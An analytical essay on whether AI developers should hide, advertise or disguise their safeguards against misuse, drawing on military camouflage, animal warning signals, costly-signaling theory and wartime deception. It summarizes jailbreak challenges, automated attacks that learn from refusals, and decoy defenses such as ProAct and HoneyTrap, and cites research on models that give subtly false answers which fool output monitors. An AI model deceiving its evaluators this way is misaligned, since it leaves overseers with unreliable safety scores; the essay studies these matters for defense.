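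Developers who rely on secrecy may not be able to tell how long it will last. Shostack, a security specialist who reviewed Swire's paper, objected that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and Swire agreed that this is often true. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply from a Princeton technology policy center, defends Kerckhoffs by arguing that we can calculate the effort needed to guess a random key but can't predict how hard it will be to guess a secret design. Armies still rely on the second kind of secret when they have no alternative. They hide a troopship's route, for example, because encryption can't protect the ship. This supports a modest version of Anthropic's argument, in which a company that has no robust safeguard ready hides a weaker one until it can replace it.

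### Camouflage and aerial photography

Military camouflage shows that concealment gets harder as the other side gets better at looking. French infantry went to war in 1914 in red trousers, and an artillery battery could hide from observers on the ground by standing behind a hill. Observers in aircraft could see behind the hill. Aerial photographs made hiding harder still, because an interpreter could study one for hours and compare it with one from the day before. A new track across a field or a shadow with straight edges often gave away a gun.

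The French army set up a camouflage section in 1915, staffed largely by artists, and the British formed their own the following year. Besides using paint and netting, soldiers had to keep to existing paths, because one driver taking a shortcut could expose a whole battery. They also had to hide the earth they dug up and put the nets in place before the gun arrived, since netting was useless if the enemy had already photographed the site. Camouflage became both a specialized body of knowledge and a set of habits that officers had to enforce.

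New sensors then undid some of this work. Healthy leaves strongly reflect near-infrared light, which the human eye cannot see, but most ordinary green paint does not. During the Second World War, Kodak produced an infrared-sensitive color film to help interpreters detect camouflage. Living plants appeared red on it, while painted surfaces and dying cut branches appeared in other colors. A gun that matched the surrounding trees to the eye could still stand out on the film. Chemists developed green paints that also reflected infrared, which restored some of the concealment. Thermal cameras later detected the heat of engines and bodies, which paint did little to hide.

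Camouflage therefore works against particular sensors, and a defender may not know which ones the other side has. A statistical test may detect a silent safeguard that a person reading the answers would not notice. The detector that Chen and colleagues used to recognize unlearning is like infrared film in that it picks up differences a reader would miss. If the developer of an open-weight model also released an earlier version, comparing the two may reveal the safeguard, just as a photograph taken before the nets went up may reveal a gun.

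Armies kept using camouflage despite these setbacks because it delayed detection and forced the enemy to put more resources into searching. They could also repaint their equipment. Similarly, a company can change a hosted model's safeguard when someone invents a new test to detect it. But it can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a modification hidden there has to withstand every detection method anyone develops while the model is still in use.

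### When states reveal what they have hidden

Governments also have reasons to give up military secrets voluntarily. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses *clandestine capabilities*, which may stop working once an adversary knows about them. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a method of disabling missiles may depend on a weakness that the enemy could fix. Secrecy keeps such a method usable in war, but a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. If a government merely announces the weapon, the adversary may not believe it, and a demonstration may show the adversary how to respond.

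Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability in peacetime if it might be able to duplicate the capability, so that losing it would matter less, and if it doubts the adversary's ability to develop countermeasures.

Their main Cold War case is submarine tracking. In the 1960s the United States was very successful at following Soviet ballistic missile submarines. American leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviet Union would respond, for example by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who did respond, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. The case shows that secrecy can protect something valuable for a long time, but that a leak can suddenly end that protection.

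For AI, the theory implies that the best choice depends on the modification. Data filtering seems safe to reveal because it never depended on secrecy. For a classifier on a company's own servers, the two conditions conflict. The company can build a replacement, which favors revealing the classifier, but attackers may quickly find a way around the existing one, which favors hiding it. The case for secrecy is strongest for unlearning in an open-weight model, because the developer cannot replace it in existing copies and attackers may be able to reverse it with little effort. But this is also the modification that attackers have the best tools for finding.

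The theory is a limited guide for companies. It explains what governments tend to do, which isn't always what they should do. American officials could also study one main adversary and judge how slowly its bureaucracy would react, but an AI company faces many attackers it cannot identify. The quickest may share a countermeasure with the rest.

Holmes (2020), a professor at the US Naval War College, adds in *Article Review 145* that there are options between concealing and revealing. A navy can show that it can hit ships at a certain range while keeping the missile's technical details secret. Anthropic did something similar when it disclosed the silent safeguard in Fable 5, but it also hid when the safeguard acted.

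Holmes also warns that a completely secret weapon may perform badly because its users never practice with it under realistic conditions. The same is true of secret safeguards. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible ways past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. Researchers would find it much harder to report a way past a silent safeguard, because they would not know whether it had acted.

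In *Correspondence*, a published exchange, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk that revealing a capability helps the technology spread. This risk is a serious reason to conceal weapons, but a much weaker reason to conceal safety modifications, because a developer may want its rivals to copy them.

Concealment can also encourage attacks. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that rivals who don't know about a country's secret capabilities may be too confident of winning, perhaps enough to use force. Similarly, an attacker who doesn't know about a safeguard may make an attempt that a warning would have prevented. These extra attempts matter little if the safeguard holds, but if the developer hid it because it is fragile, each one is another chance to break it.

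## The case for deliberate warning signals

A warning can make a good defense safer by reducing the number of attempts on it. Suppose every attempt on a model has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 attempts, it is about 10%. A warning that deterred nine in ten attackers would therefore cut the risk from 63% to 10% without any improvement to the defense. The reduction would be smaller if the warning mostly deterred attackers who had little chance of succeeding anyway.

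A warning can also be easy to issue and reveal very little. In the hypothetical example of the novice and the expert, a warning without a technical description deterred both, provided they believed it. Field studies would have to show how often real attackers give up. For half a century, biologists and economists have studied why anyone should believe a warning.

### Warning coloration

Many poisonous or foul-tasting animals have bright colors that make them easy to find. Biologists call this *aposematism*, or warning coloration. Poison alone protects an individual animal poorly, because a predator usually discovers it by biting. Predators that learn to connect the color with the bad experience leave the next animal of that color alone. The predators benefit too, because they avoid a harmful meal.

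Lehmann and colleagues studied how this arises in a simulation whose "animals" were small programs that ate, reproduced and mutated. They varied how much a predator lost by eating poisonous prey, and ran each setting 30 times. When the loss was less than about a fifth of the predator's stored food, predators seldom evolved to avoid poisonous prey. Above that level they almost always did. These predators inherited their avoidance rather than learning it, but warnings in general seem to work only if ignoring them hurts. A refusal from a chatbot delays an attacker by a few seconds, which is a weaker penalty than losing an account or wasting several weeks.

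Song, Lee and Jablonski (2020), in *Evolution of switchable aposematism*, describe the drawbacks of conspicuous warning signals, which make prey easier to detect, don't deter every predator, and have no meaning yet for inexperienced predators. Some animals reduce these drawbacks by hiding the signal until a predator approaches or attacks. In 88,128 runs of a simulation, signals shown on approach tended to evolve when prey were easy to find anyway and predators learned at a moderate speed. Signals shown only after an attack tended to evolve when prey were hard to find and predators learned slowly.

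A popular chatbot is easy to find anyway, so its developer gains little by keeping it inconspicuous. The developer can still either advertise the chatbot's safeguards to everyone or show a warning only to people who make a forbidden request. The second option draws less attention and resembles a signal shown on approach.

### Harmless and harmful mimics

Once predators avoid a pattern, other species can benefit from having it. In *Müllerian mimicry*, several defended species look alike, so fewer of each die while predators learn to avoid them. If the predators in a forest must taste 100 animals before they learn a pattern, two equally common species lose 100 animals each if their patterns differ, but only about 50 each if they share one. AI companies with real safeguards could benefit similarly from a common style of warning, because an attacker who had lost an account at one company would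 know what the notice meant at the next.

In *Batesian mimicry*, a harmless species copies a defended one, which makes the warning less informative. Suppose a predator gains 1 unit of food from a harmless animal and loses k units by eating a poisonous one. If a share t of the animals with the pattern are really poisonous, the predator should leave them all alone when

t × k > 1 − t, or t > 1/(1 + k)

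More than half of the animals must be poisonous for the warning to work if the poison is mild (k = 1), but one in ten is enough if it is severe (k = 9). This fits a prediction Lehmann and colleagues cite, that highly toxic species can support more numerous and less accurate mimics. In their own simulation, prey clearly preferred to copy the poisonous type only when the poison was strong enough for predators to avoid it.

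Successful warnings tend to invite bluffs, and a company with no safeguards could easily copy another company's notice. But unlike a bird, an attacker who discovers the bluff can tell thousands of others. That would quickly expose the bluffing company, but also lead attackers to doubt honest companies that used the same notice.

### What keeps a signal honest

In the 1970s the economist Michael Spence studied how buyers can judge quality they cannot see. His best-known case was the job market, where a degree can be evidence of an applicant's ability if studying is easier for able people. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), following Spence, defines this kind of signal as an activity whose cost varies with the quality of what the seller offers.

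In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued instead that peahens can trust a peacock's train because it makes survival harder, and only a fit male can survive with such a handicap. He extended this *Handicap Principle* to all signals, claiming that they had to handicap the signaler to be reliable. Many biologists were skeptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which honest signals evolve if each increase in the signal harms low-quality males more than high-quality males. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, and the Handicap Principle became the standard explanation.

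Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misread his own model. Each male in the model invests the amount in his signal that most benefits a male in his condition, so nothing is wasted. The signal is honest because that amount differs between males. The fitness an honest male loses by signaling is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Penn and Számadó want biologists to abandon the Handicap Principle.

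A later model makes the point more generally. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, consider a sender of quality q who asks a receiver for an amount z of some resource. Let ẑ be the amount that the receiver would want to give if it knew q. When the sender's benefit B and the trade-offs of signaling add together, the sender's payoff near the honest request is approximately

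B(ẑ) + D(q) − ε(z − ẑ)²

where ε is positive. The last term makes any exaggeration a losing move. D(q) is what signaling costs or earns an honest sender, and it has no effect on whether exaggeration pays. It can be a large cost, zero, or even a gain.

People behave roughly this way in the laboratory. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) had 196 students in Budapest play a game in which strong and weak senders tried to win 1,200 forints from receivers who could not see which type they were. When a strong-looking signal cost weak senders 1,500 forints extra and strong senders only 200, 71% of signals were honest, compared with 49% when neither type paid extra. It made no significant difference whether honest strong senders paid 100 forints, paid nothing or received 100. Even with the unequal costs, receivers made the right decision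 only 58% of the time.

A warning about a defense is honest if a well-defended developer gains more than it loses from sending the warning, while a poorly defended developer would lose more than it gains. Meeting this condition doesn't require anyone to waste money.

### Two developers invite attacks

In an invented case, two AI companies, one with strong safeguards and one with weak ones, are each thinking of offering the public a $50,000 prize for breaking its model. The contest costs $30,000 to run. A company whose model survives gains $400,000 because some attackers decide to leave it alone. A company whose model fails pays the prize and loses $1 million in reputation and business. Contestants have a 10% chance of breaking the strong model and an 80% chance of breaking the weak one.

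| | Strong company | Weak company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from deterrence | $360,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of running the contest | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected loss from a break | $105,000 | $840,000 |
| **Net result** | **+$225,000** | **−$790,000** |

Only the strong company holds the contest, so attackers have good reason to believe that a company holding one is well defended.

With these numbers, the contest separates the two companies across a wide range of penalties, from a $12,500 loss of reputation to a $3.25 million one. Below that range the weak company also enters, and above it even the strong one stays out. If the free testing is worth $150,000 to each company, the strong one comes out $15,000 ahead on the contest itself, before counting any benefit from deterrence, while the weak one still loses $640,000 overall.

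Wasteful spending would be a less effective signal. If each company could instead spend $200,000 on advertisements calling its model secure, and attackers believed them, both companies would gain $400,000. Both would therefore advertise, and attackers would soon learn to ignore the advertisements.

A company can also make the contest a less reliable signal by defining a "break" too narrowly. Suppose the weak company's definition cuts contestants' chance of success from 80% to 15%. The company now expects to gain $152,500 from the contest, and attackers can no longer tell it from the strong company unless they read the rules closely.

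Honest warnings also make silence informative. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an informed AI can publicly prove that a defender is strong. When the defender is strong, the AI discloses this and the attacker stays away. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. Averaged over strong and weak types, the defender does worse than it would without the AI. The defender could avoid this by having the AI commit in advance to reveal nothing.

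Contests could do the same among AI companies, protecting the strong ones while pointing attackers toward the rest. A single company could also point attackers toward its own weak areas by publicizing its biology safeguards and saying nothing about cybersecurity. This doesn't defeat the case for warnings, but it suggests that a company should decide what to disclose before it knows which results are flattering.

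### Four kinds of costly signal

A prize for breaking a model is one way to put something at stake. Quek classifies costly signals by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the final cost depends on what happens afterward. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for Georgetown University's technology policy center CSET, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply the resulting four types to AI. Their examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands), investment in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing verification of AI systems (installment costs) and investment in models that are easier to interpret (reducible costs). They focus mainly on how governments and companies reveal their intentions to one another, but the types also fit warnings to attackers.

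| Type | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later events? | Possible warning about a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building an expensive testing laboratory |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Committing to fund a monitoring team for years |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it fails | Promising a prize to anyone who breaks the safeguard |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender recovers money if it succeeds | Depositing money that the company gets back if the safeguard holds |

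*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same types to the question of how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest find sunk and installment costs poorly suited to this because an aggressive state would incur them too, having even more to gain from being left alone until it is ready. Similarly, a badly defended AI company has the most to gain from deterrence because its defenses would fail. Building an expensive laboratory may well improve a company's safeguards, but the expense doesn't prove that they have improved. Prizes and deposits are better evidence because a badly defended company expects to lose them.

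Audiences may not follow this logic. In Quek's experiments, all four types of costly signal made a threat more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. A costly display that proves little might therefore still impress some attackers.

Patell and Guest also warn that a state's intentions can change after it has sent its signal. The effectiveness of safeguards can change too, since a company may release a new model or somebody may invent a new attack. Last year's contest is then weak evidence about the current product.

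Public pledges constrain a company only if breaking them would do it serious harm. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a central safety commitment as competition grew. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. The criticism harmed Anthropic, but evidently not enough to make it keep its pledge.

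### What a warning could consist of

The simplest warning is a sentence saying that the company monitors requests and blocks harmful ones. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes judging such signals by how hard they are to send without doing what they imply. A sentence scores badly on this test. Published test results, public challenges, audit reports and account bans should do better, to differing degrees.

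Published results can show attackers roughly how much effort they would need. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a guarded Anthropic model to answer ten forbidden questions. The company offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that worked on all ten, and nobody found one. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed by that goal and would have counted a method that worked on only some of the questions as a worrying gap. This is again the problem of easy rules, although Anthropic at least stated its rules openly.

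Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025 (The Decoder, 2025). HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and two combined several methods. These figures might convince a novice that breaking the system takes far more work than it is worth, but they might also convince an expert that it can be done.

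A challenge that nobody beats may still be weak evidence that a system is secure. Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, recalls a prize offered in the 1980s for recovering a message encrypted with a cipher called FEAL. Nobody won, yet cryptographers later broke the cipher repeatedly. Contests often have arbitrary rules, the sponsor cannot tell how much competent work people did, and the prizes are usually too small. Schneier calculated that $10,000 would buy two weeks of a good codebreaker's time at $125 an hour. He preferred contests that fully described the system and rewarded the best criticism of any kind. A developer that wants its challenge to serve as a credible warning could follow that model, but it would have to disclose more about its system's design.

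An audit report means people must trust the auditor instead of the company. It satisfies the honesty condition if auditors refuse to endorse weak safeguards, or would suffer for doing so. That depends on the auditors' independence and access, and on whether outsiders can check claims about safeguards at all.

Account bans come closest to the wasp's sting, because an attacker who loses an account after a forbidden request learns from experience that somebody was watching. A company with poor monitoring would have trouble catching attackers reliably enough to teach them this. It could more easily publish an inflated count of bans, or raise the count by banning innocent people. Bans also deter little if attackers can open a new account in five minutes.

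### When a boast attracts attackers

The main objection is that some people attack a target because it is supposed to be invulnerable. In late 2001 the software company Oracle began advertising its products as "unbreakable." Its marketing chief told reporters that weekly attacks on the company's website rose from roughly 3,000 to 30,000 within seven weeks (The Irish Times, *Oracle's 'unbreakable' boast attracting hackers*). Oracle's security chief later called the campaign "flinging down the gauntlet" and said the increase was from 2,000 to 30,000 port scans, which are checks for possible ways into a network (iTnews, *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise*).

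A warning lowers p, the attacker's estimated chance of success, but a boast can also raise V, the value of the prize. With the design kept secret, the expert in the earlier example had an 18% chance of winning $10,000 at a cost of $2,500, and so did not attack. If fame for beating an "unbreakable" model is worth another $5,000, the expected gain rises from $1,800 to $2,700 and the expert attacks. The novice, with a 10% chance, still stays away, so the boast attracts only the more capable attacker.

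The Oracle figures are striking but hard to interpret. They come from the company itself, and a port scan is much less serious than a real attack. Oracle's marketing chief said that many attackers were looking for flaws in Windows NT, which the website did not use. Such attempts suggest unskilled people or automatic programs that try every server they find, so some of the increase may have been unrelated to the advertisements. Oracle said that none of the attacks had succeeded. But a firm of professional analysts soon reported three flaws in Oracle's products, according to CRN's *Breaking the Unbreakable?*. An analyst at the firm cautioned companies against issuing public security challenges.

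Defenders of warnings can reply that Oracle advertised the wrong thing. An attacker can win fame by disproving a claim to be "unbreakable," but would gain little from disproving "we log forbidden requests and close accounts." CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that deciding whether to reveal a capability also involves deciding how and through which channels. A notice that appears after a forbidden request reaches the people it is meant to deter without challenging everyone else.

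Developers can also offer a prize to people who break a model and report the method privately. This may satisfy someone who wants recognition, but not someone who wants help with a weapon. The contest then occupies some of the skilled people whom the developer's boast attracted, and the developer learns what to fix. This approach works less well for open-weight models, and it fails if the winner chooses to publish the method immediately.

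In July 2026, OpenAI turned its challenge on biological risks into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). At Schneier's 1998 rate, that would pay for ten weeks of expert work. A private program can keep successful methods from the public more easily than an open contest can. But it is a weaker warning, because attackers can see the size of the prize but not how many people tried to win it.

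## The case for decoys and misleading answers

An attacker who gets a refusal knows to try something else. The case for decoys starts from this problem, as does the case for hidden safeguards. Developers use decoys to make attackers believe they have already succeeded, unlike warnings, which are meant to make attackers expect failure.

In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran an automated attack against a filter on incoming requests. In this attack, one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another model complies. Of the attacks that got through, which appear to be the only ones counted, 12% did so at the first attempt, 36% within three, 80% within four and all within five. Extra attempts would raise the total even if the attacker learned nothing, but the jump at the fourth attempt suggests that the attacking model was learning from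 the refusals.

A plausible false answer can end this process. Suppose each attempt has a chance q of really succeeding, and the developer answers every failed attempt with a decoy that convinces the attacker with probability d. A convinced attacker stops. If the attacker would otherwise keep trying indefinitely, the chance of a real success is

q / (q + (1 − q) × d)

With q = 5% and no decoys, the attacker always gets through eventually. If decoys convince the attacker 80% of the time, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 6%. Even decoys that work only 10% of the time cut it to about 34%. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that a filter that only refuses has to catch every harmful attempt in a long attack, while one that triggers a decoy may need to catch just one.

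### Decoy answers from language models

Zhao and colleagues' system, ProAct, acts only when the protected model refuses a request. A second language model then writes a false answer. This model works from a short summary of the request, which makes it less likely to produce something harmful by accident. A third model checks whether the answer looks harmful and relevant, and sends it back with criticisms until it passes or the system runs out of attempts. Some answers are meaningless strings of emoji or code that supposedly contain detailed instructions.

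Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models with four automated attacks and four sets of harmful requests. In half of the 96 combinations, attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. In the best case, the success rate fell from 94% to zero. ProAct did worst against an attack that unfolds over a whole conversation, which in one case still succeeded 69% of the time, down from 79%. When the researchers added a filter on the model's answers, the same attack succeeded at most 2% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini.

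The attackers in these tests were programs that relied on a language model to decide when they had succeeded. Such judges were easy to fool, and GPT-5 gave the decoys an average of 4.52 out of 5 for compliance. A person would probably try to decode the emoji and find nothing. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a study in which human testers fell for decoys on ordinary computer networks about 37% of the time, but a fake password file is easier to make convincing than a fake set of instructions.

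*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense meant to keep attackers busy instead of sending them away satisfied. One of its four AI agents stalls with vague replies, another gives answers that seem to bring the attacker closer to success, a third records the attacker's methods, and the fourth coordinates the rest. Li and colleagues tested the system on 100 attack conversations of three to ten turns and compared it with four other defenses.

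| Model | Attack success with the best other defense | Attack success with HoneyTrap | Misleading answers with HoneyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4% | 6.4% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 11.8% | 5.7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | 22.2% | 14.0% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.4% | 9.4% | 67% |

All four models were old by 2026. The last column is also weaker evidence than it appears, because language models judged which answers were misleading and nobody measured whether an attacker believed those answers.

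ProAct and HoneyTrap run outside the model, so someone who downloads the model's weights would not get them. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, train the model itself to produce useless answers when its other defenses fail. They had an uncensored model write at least about 1,000 decoys that sound harmful but don't work. In one decoy, the first step in building malware is to tap the Ctrl key three times.

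Their training penalizes both decoys and genuinely harmful answers, so a refusal is still the best outcome. It then adds a preference for the decoy over the harmful answer, through the penalty

−log σ(β × [s(decoy) − s(harmful) − m])

Here s is the average log-probability the model assigns to the tokens of an answer, m is a margin, β sets how sharply the penalty responds, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is large when the model is more likely to give the harmful answer than the decoy, and becomes small once s is higher for the decoy by more than m.

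Four common automated judges flagged between 84% and 95% of the decoys as harmful, nearly the same rate as for real harmful answers. People rated the decoys much less useful than the real answers, at 1.50 versus 3.38 on a scale from 0 to 4. A stronger automated judge, told to look for usable detail, flagged 36% of the decoys and 78% of the real answers. An attacker can therefore identify many of these decoys by using a better judge or reading the answers, though either makes a large automated attack more expensive.

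The training lowered average attack success in seven of eight settings, but in the eighth it rose from 47% to 55%. Human raters also found the answers that attackers extracted from one model less useful, with scores falling from 2.43 to 1.71 under one defense and from 1.95 to 0.84 under another. But the training did not consistently help against a stronger attacker who could optimize the model's inputs using real harmful answers. This is a serious limitation for open-weight models, because their attackers can do this. Simko and colleagues warn that stronger defenses can create a false sense of security.

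Decoys could also help a developer learn about attackers. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes a "bait model" that adds follow-up questions to its decoy answers, so that attackers reveal more of what they want. The paper reports no large-scale measurements.

### Cloudflare's maze for crawlers

The internet company Cloudflare already uses decoys against unwanted crawlers, programs that collect web pages, often to train AI models. Some crawlers ignore a website's instructions to stay out. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (Cloudflare, 2025) explains that blocking them can alert their operators, who then change their methods. Cloudflare's customers can instead turn on AI Labyrinth, a feature that leads suspected crawlers into a series of AI-generated pages, where they waste time and computing power.

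The maze also identifies crawlers. Its links are invisible to human visitors, and Cloudflare reasons that no real person would follow four of them into a mass of AI-generated text. It records which visitors do and uses that data to improve its detection of other bots. Cloudflare announced the feature publicly but tries to make individual decoys hard to spot.

Cloudflare gave no figures for how much crawling the feature prevented. Its design solves two problems that are much harder for a chatbot. Human visitors never see the decoys, and the pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the protected website, so a crawler that copies them won't spread falsehoods. A chatbot has no such way to keep decoys from honest users, and an answer full of irrelevant facts would convince few people who had asked for something specific.

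### Operation Fortitude

Fooling a human enemy for several months takes much more than one plausible answer. At the Tehran Conference in November 1943, Allied leaders decided to invade France in the first half of 1944 and to support the invasion with a deception campaign (Donovan 2002, *Strategic Deception*). Operation Fortitude South, one of the campaign's main parts, aimed to convince German commanders that the Allies would land at the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France closest to England, instead of in Normandy, the real target.

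The Allies invented much of an army group, called FUSAG, and placed it in southeast England under General George Patton, whom the Germans respected. WW2 Days' *OPERATION FORTITUDE DECEPTION READY FOR LIVE TESTING* lists the evidence the Allies supplied: dummy camps, tanks and landing craft, radio traffic between nonexistent units, leaks through diplomats, and soldiers who wore the group's insignia in public. German analysts could easily have doubted any one item, but they kept finding the same story in different places.

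The best evidence came from double agents. The British security service had caught the German agents in Britain and turned some of them. *Double Cross 1944* (2024), a review of Ben Macintyre's book about the operation, calls six of these double agents its linchpin. The most famous was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard code-named Garbo, who claimed to run a network of informants. English Heritage, which looks after historic sites in England, credits his invented reports with a crucial role in the success of the Normandy invasion.

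Garbo's British handlers gave the Germans some true information to make the false information believable. They had him send a warning of the invasion a few hours before the first troops reached the beaches, too late for Germany to make much use of it. The German radio operator did not pick it up until later that morning. Three days later, Garbo reported that Normandy was a diversion and that Patton's army was still waiting in England. The German command kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landing.

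The Allies could also check whether the Germans believed the story. British codebreakers read many German military messages through a program called Ultra. American codebreakers read reports from the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, who wrote shortly before the invasion that Hitler expected diversions elsewhere and then the main attack across the Strait of Dover. The planners could therefore build on the parts of the story the Germans believed and drop the parts they ignored.

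Historians cannot say exactly how much Fortitude contributed to the victory. Maxmin (2016), in *British Double Agents and Operation Fortitude*, credits it with keeping Allied casualties far below what commanders had expected. Allied aircraft had also helped by destroying bridges and railways, and German commanders disagreed about where to keep their tanks. But the intercepted messages are strong evidence that the Germans believed the story.

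### Dazzle painting

The deceivers who used dazzle painting in the First World War misunderstood their own success. A ship is hard to hide at sea because its smoke gives it away and the light keeps changing. In 1917 the British artist Norman Wilkinson proposed covering ships in bold, clashing stripes instead. A submarine commander had to aim a torpedo at where the ship was going to be, and Wilkinson hoped the stripes would make its course harder to judge.

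Wartime losses never settled whether dazzle paint worked. An Admiralty committee found no clear evidence that it protected ships, but recommended keeping it because crews liked it. In 1919 an American student named Leo Blodgett had observers look at painted model ships through a periscope and estimate their direction. He found large errors and attributed them to the paint.

Meese and Strong (2025) reanalyzed Blodgett's data in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on* and found that the paint twisted a ship's apparent direction by only about 7°. A much larger error of about 19° to 23° came from what they call the horizon effect. A distant ship tends to look as if it is traveling along the horizon, whatever its real course. Depending on that course, the twist from the paint could add to this error or partly cancel it.

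Blodgett's main mistake was a poor comparison with unpainted ships. When Meese and Strong edited the stripes out of his photographs and tested people on both versions, the horizon effect appeared in both, according to Popular Science's *The illusory reality of WWI dazzle camouflage, re-examined*. In The Orkney News' *dazzle with an additional twist navy camouflage in ww1* (2025), they call the old result "deceiving the deceivers" and add that nobody yet knows how much these errors would have spoiled a torpedo's aim.

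Li and colleagues report that HoneyTrap, an AI decoy, does not harm ordinary conversations, since four models using it had average helpfulness scores between 7.1 and 8.4. But they give no scores for the same models without HoneyTrap, so readers can't tell whether it made the answers worse.

### What a deception needs

Fortitude worked partly because the Germans already expected a landing at Calais, the obvious place, and the Allies only had to encourage that belief. A chatbot's developer has a similar advantage, because somebody who has spent an hour trying to break a model hopes that the latest attempt has worked. An automated attack is even easier to fool, since it stops as soon as its judge reports success.

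It is harder for a company to tell whether a decoy worked. The company can see that an account stopped asking, but not whether the attacker believed the decoy, lost interest or moved to another company's model. Zhao and colleagues could read the attacking program's verdicts, much as the Allies could read intercepted messages, but a company can't see what a real attacker concluded.

Secrecy may be even harder. Very few people knew both that Britain controlled the German spies and that it was reading German messages. By contrast, researchers have published the AI methods, so any attacker who reads the literature knows that an apparent success may be false. In the calculation above, if an attacker's suspicion cuts the decoys' success rate from 80% to 10%, the chance of a real breach rises from 6% to 34%.

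An attacker who suspects decoys also has more work to do. If 5% of attempts succeed and the rest produce decoys, only one apparent success in twenty is real, so the attacker has to test each answer or give up. Testing is easy for computer code, which the attacker can run, but slow, expensive and dangerous for a laboratory method. Decoys should therefore be most useful on subjects where attackers can't easily check an answer, either by testing it or by consulting another model or a textbook.

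Germany could not check much either, because it had few chances to photograph southern England and its supposed spies there worked for the British. By contrast, an attacker using a chatbot can repeat a question from a new account and compare the answers. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can also examine its internal activity. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give subtly wrong answers to harmful requests without being trained to do so. Simple probes of the models' internal activity reliably detected the false answers.

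### When a decoy reaches the wrong person

The most obvious risk of decoys is that they mislead honest users. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious ones but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. If the chatbot answers every flagged request with a decoy, it sends 95 decoys to attackers and about 1,000 to honest users. Those users may act on a false answer about a chemical or a medicine, whereas after a refusal they would know to look elsewhere.

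Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct did not change two models' scores on a test of following ordinary instructions. This is expected because ProAct acts only after a refusal, and models seldom refuse such instructions. The test didn't cover the harmless but suspicious-looking questions that models wrongly refuse, where decoys would do the most damage.

Discovering a decoy also makes people less likely to believe true statements. If the Germans had learned that Garbo was a double agent, they could have dismissed his other reports and started to doubt the rest of their spies. They might also have worked out the real plan by assuming the opposite of what he told them. People sometimes need to believe a chatbot when it says that a mixture is poisonous or that a method won't work. A user who knows that it lies about dangerous subjects may ignore these warnings.

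Misleading answers can also fool the company's own testers. Panfilov and colleagues studied false answers that deceived every monitor they tested that looked only at a model's outputs, which made the models' safety scores unreliable. More capable models were better at this deception. Adding decoys on purpose could cause a similar problem by making a safe model look broken. If testers get used to dismissing harmful-looking answers as decoys, they may overlook a real failure.

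### Saddam Hussein's two audiences

A bluff can also mislead people it was not meant to fool. Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were essentially gone after 1991, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the 2004 report by the American-led team that searched for them. Saddam Hussein did not make this clear to the world, and Charles Duelfer, who led the search, concluded that he was deliberately ambiguous mainly to deter Iran. RFE/RL reported that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons.

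After his capture, Saddam gave an FBI agent a similar explanation, saying that he had feared looking weak to Iran (The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Saddam Hussein lied about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2009) describes the interview transcripts). The agent said in HeraldNet's *Hussein sought to bluff Iranians* that Saddam had expected the United States to respond with nothing worse than a four-day air attack like the one in 1998. Instead, an American-led coalition, whose leaders justified the war largely by the weapons he no longer had, invaded Iraq in 2003 and removed him from power.

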